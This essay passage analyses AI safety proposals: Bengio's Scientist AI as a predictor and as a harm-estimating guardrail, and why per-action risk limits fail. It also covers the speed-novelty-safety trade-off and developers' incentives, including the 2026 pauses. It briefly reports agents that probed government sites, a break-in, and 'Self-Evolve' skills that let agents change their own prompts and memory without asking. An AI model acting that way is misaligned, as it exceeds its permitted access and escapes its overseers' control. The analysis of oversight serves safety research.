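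Some researchers argue that an AI system that only estimates probabilities could speed up research without acting on the world, because those probabilities are enough to design experiments. Suppose two theories in chemistry are equally likely. One experiment would succeed 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% if the second is. Another would succeed 60% of the time under the first and 50% under the second. A success in the first experiment would raise the probability of the first theory from 50% to 90%, while a success in the second would raise it only to about 55%. The system can therefore recommend the first experiment to a chemist without having any goal that depends on the result.

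Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer with more computing power. Its training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power would bring the system closer to it. A forecast can still change what it predicts, as when a published election forecast affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system answer as though it didn't exist or couldn't affect the world.

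Branwen's argument about tools is an obvious objection. If a laboratory experiment takes an hour and a person takes eight hours to read the result and order the next one, a rival whose agent runs the laboratory by itself will do nine experiments for every one done this way. Developers could remove the delay with a short program that repeatedly queries the Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve some aim and carries it out. But the program and the Scientist AI together would then be an agent, even though the Scientist AI has no goals of its own.

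Scientist AI is also a research plan, and its safety depends on how close a real system would come to the ideal one. A single best solution exists, but a trained network could be far from it, or its remaining errors could be concentrated in the dangerous cases.

The proposal looks more competitive as a guardrail, another use that Bengio and colleagues have in mind. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high, so developers could keep their agents and their speed. Because the system would also give the uncertainty of its estimates, it might filter self-set goals better than a judge that is confidently wrong.

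People would have to choose the limit carefully, though. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day that each carry a 1 in 20,000 chance. The guardrail allows all of them, and if the risks are independent, the chance of serious harm each day is about 39%. A limit on the total risk over a day or a year would avoid this.

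### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI faces an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety. Speed is the rate at which a system produces new artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well the system avoids harm. They write that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third". If so, restricting what an agent can produce would always reduce its speed or novelty, and every developer under pressure to move quickly would have a reason to give up safety.

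They call the trade-off structural but don't derive it from their definition of open-endedness, and a simple model shows that it needn't hold. Suppose safety depends on people checking each artifact before anyone uses it, and more original artifacts take longer to check:

| Artifacts a day | Hours to check each one | Checking hours available | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 100% |
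| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 100% |

The second system is twice as fast as the first and just as safe, because the checkers had time to spare. The third is more original and less safe. The fourth, whose developer has hired more checkers, is faster and more original than the first with no loss of safety. The trade-off appears only when checking is the bottleneck. It may well be the bottleneck in practice, and hiring more checkers won't help with artifacts that nobody can understand. But whether it is depends on how much people can check, which developers can measure and sometimes improve.

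Sheth and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. It reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. These numbers are alarming, but they come from one fast-growing project, with no slower one for comparison. Vulnerabilities are also common in software that is not open-ended.

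Sheth and colleagues also draw a more modest practical conclusion that doesn't depend on the triangle. They want developers to state openly how they balance the three aims, and to allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics or medicine. For bounded goal spaces, that would mean setting tighter bounds for agents that could do more harm, and hardly any for a program that invents melodies.

### Whether developers can hold back

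The third premise, that buyers will prefer agents with unrestricted goals, is open to doubt. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system without direction might spend its effort on obscure theorems or useless proteins, and they consider steering necessary for usefulness as well as safety. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a post about a 2025 journal paper, goes further and suggests that the ability to develop goals may inherently lead a system away from human norms. If so, few companies will want to pay for such a system. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a poorly restricted agent can already be too much trouble to sell.

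There is, however, some demand for agents with fewer restrictions. According to Sheth and colleagues, OpenClaw users can install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent change its own settings, prompts and memory without asking. Most of these users presumably want an agent that gets better at their chores, not one with its own goals, but they are giving up a restriction to get it. There is interest in open-ended AI inside the large developers too, since Hughes and colleagues all worked at Google DeepMind.

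A developer may also drop a restriction that is worth keeping for society as a whole. Suppose the restriction costs the developer 3% of its yearly revenue and removes a 5% yearly chance of an accident that would do damage equal to a year's revenue. The expected saving is 5% of yearly revenue, which is more than the restriction costs. But if three quarters of the damage would fall on other people, the developer saves only 1.25% and is better off without the restriction. This is the most convincing version of the third premise, and it doesn't require unrestricted agents to be much more capable. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident of this kind, since another company suffered the intrusion.

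The events of 2026 provide evidence on both sides. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days after that run resumed, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. In late September it announced a broader pause. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that training will resume only when the company is confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

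Developers under heavy competitive pressure do sometimes give up time for safety, but they did so after accidents, and their rivals carried on. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model within a week of OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic had already weakened its own commitment in February by writing the race premise into its policy. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

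Coordination could remove the disadvantage by holding every developer to the same restrictions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

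None of these pauses or promises limits the goals an agent can set itself, and an agreement to limit them would be harder to police than a pause. A large training run is difficult to hide because it uses so much computing power. But a developer can delete a restriction from a prompt in a minute, so an outside evaluator who read the prompt on Monday would know little about what customers were using on Tuesday. Evaluators could more easily verify a restriction built into an agent's design, such as the tidying robot's two-number code, but general agents built on language models, where competition is fiercest, don't have goal spaces of that kind.
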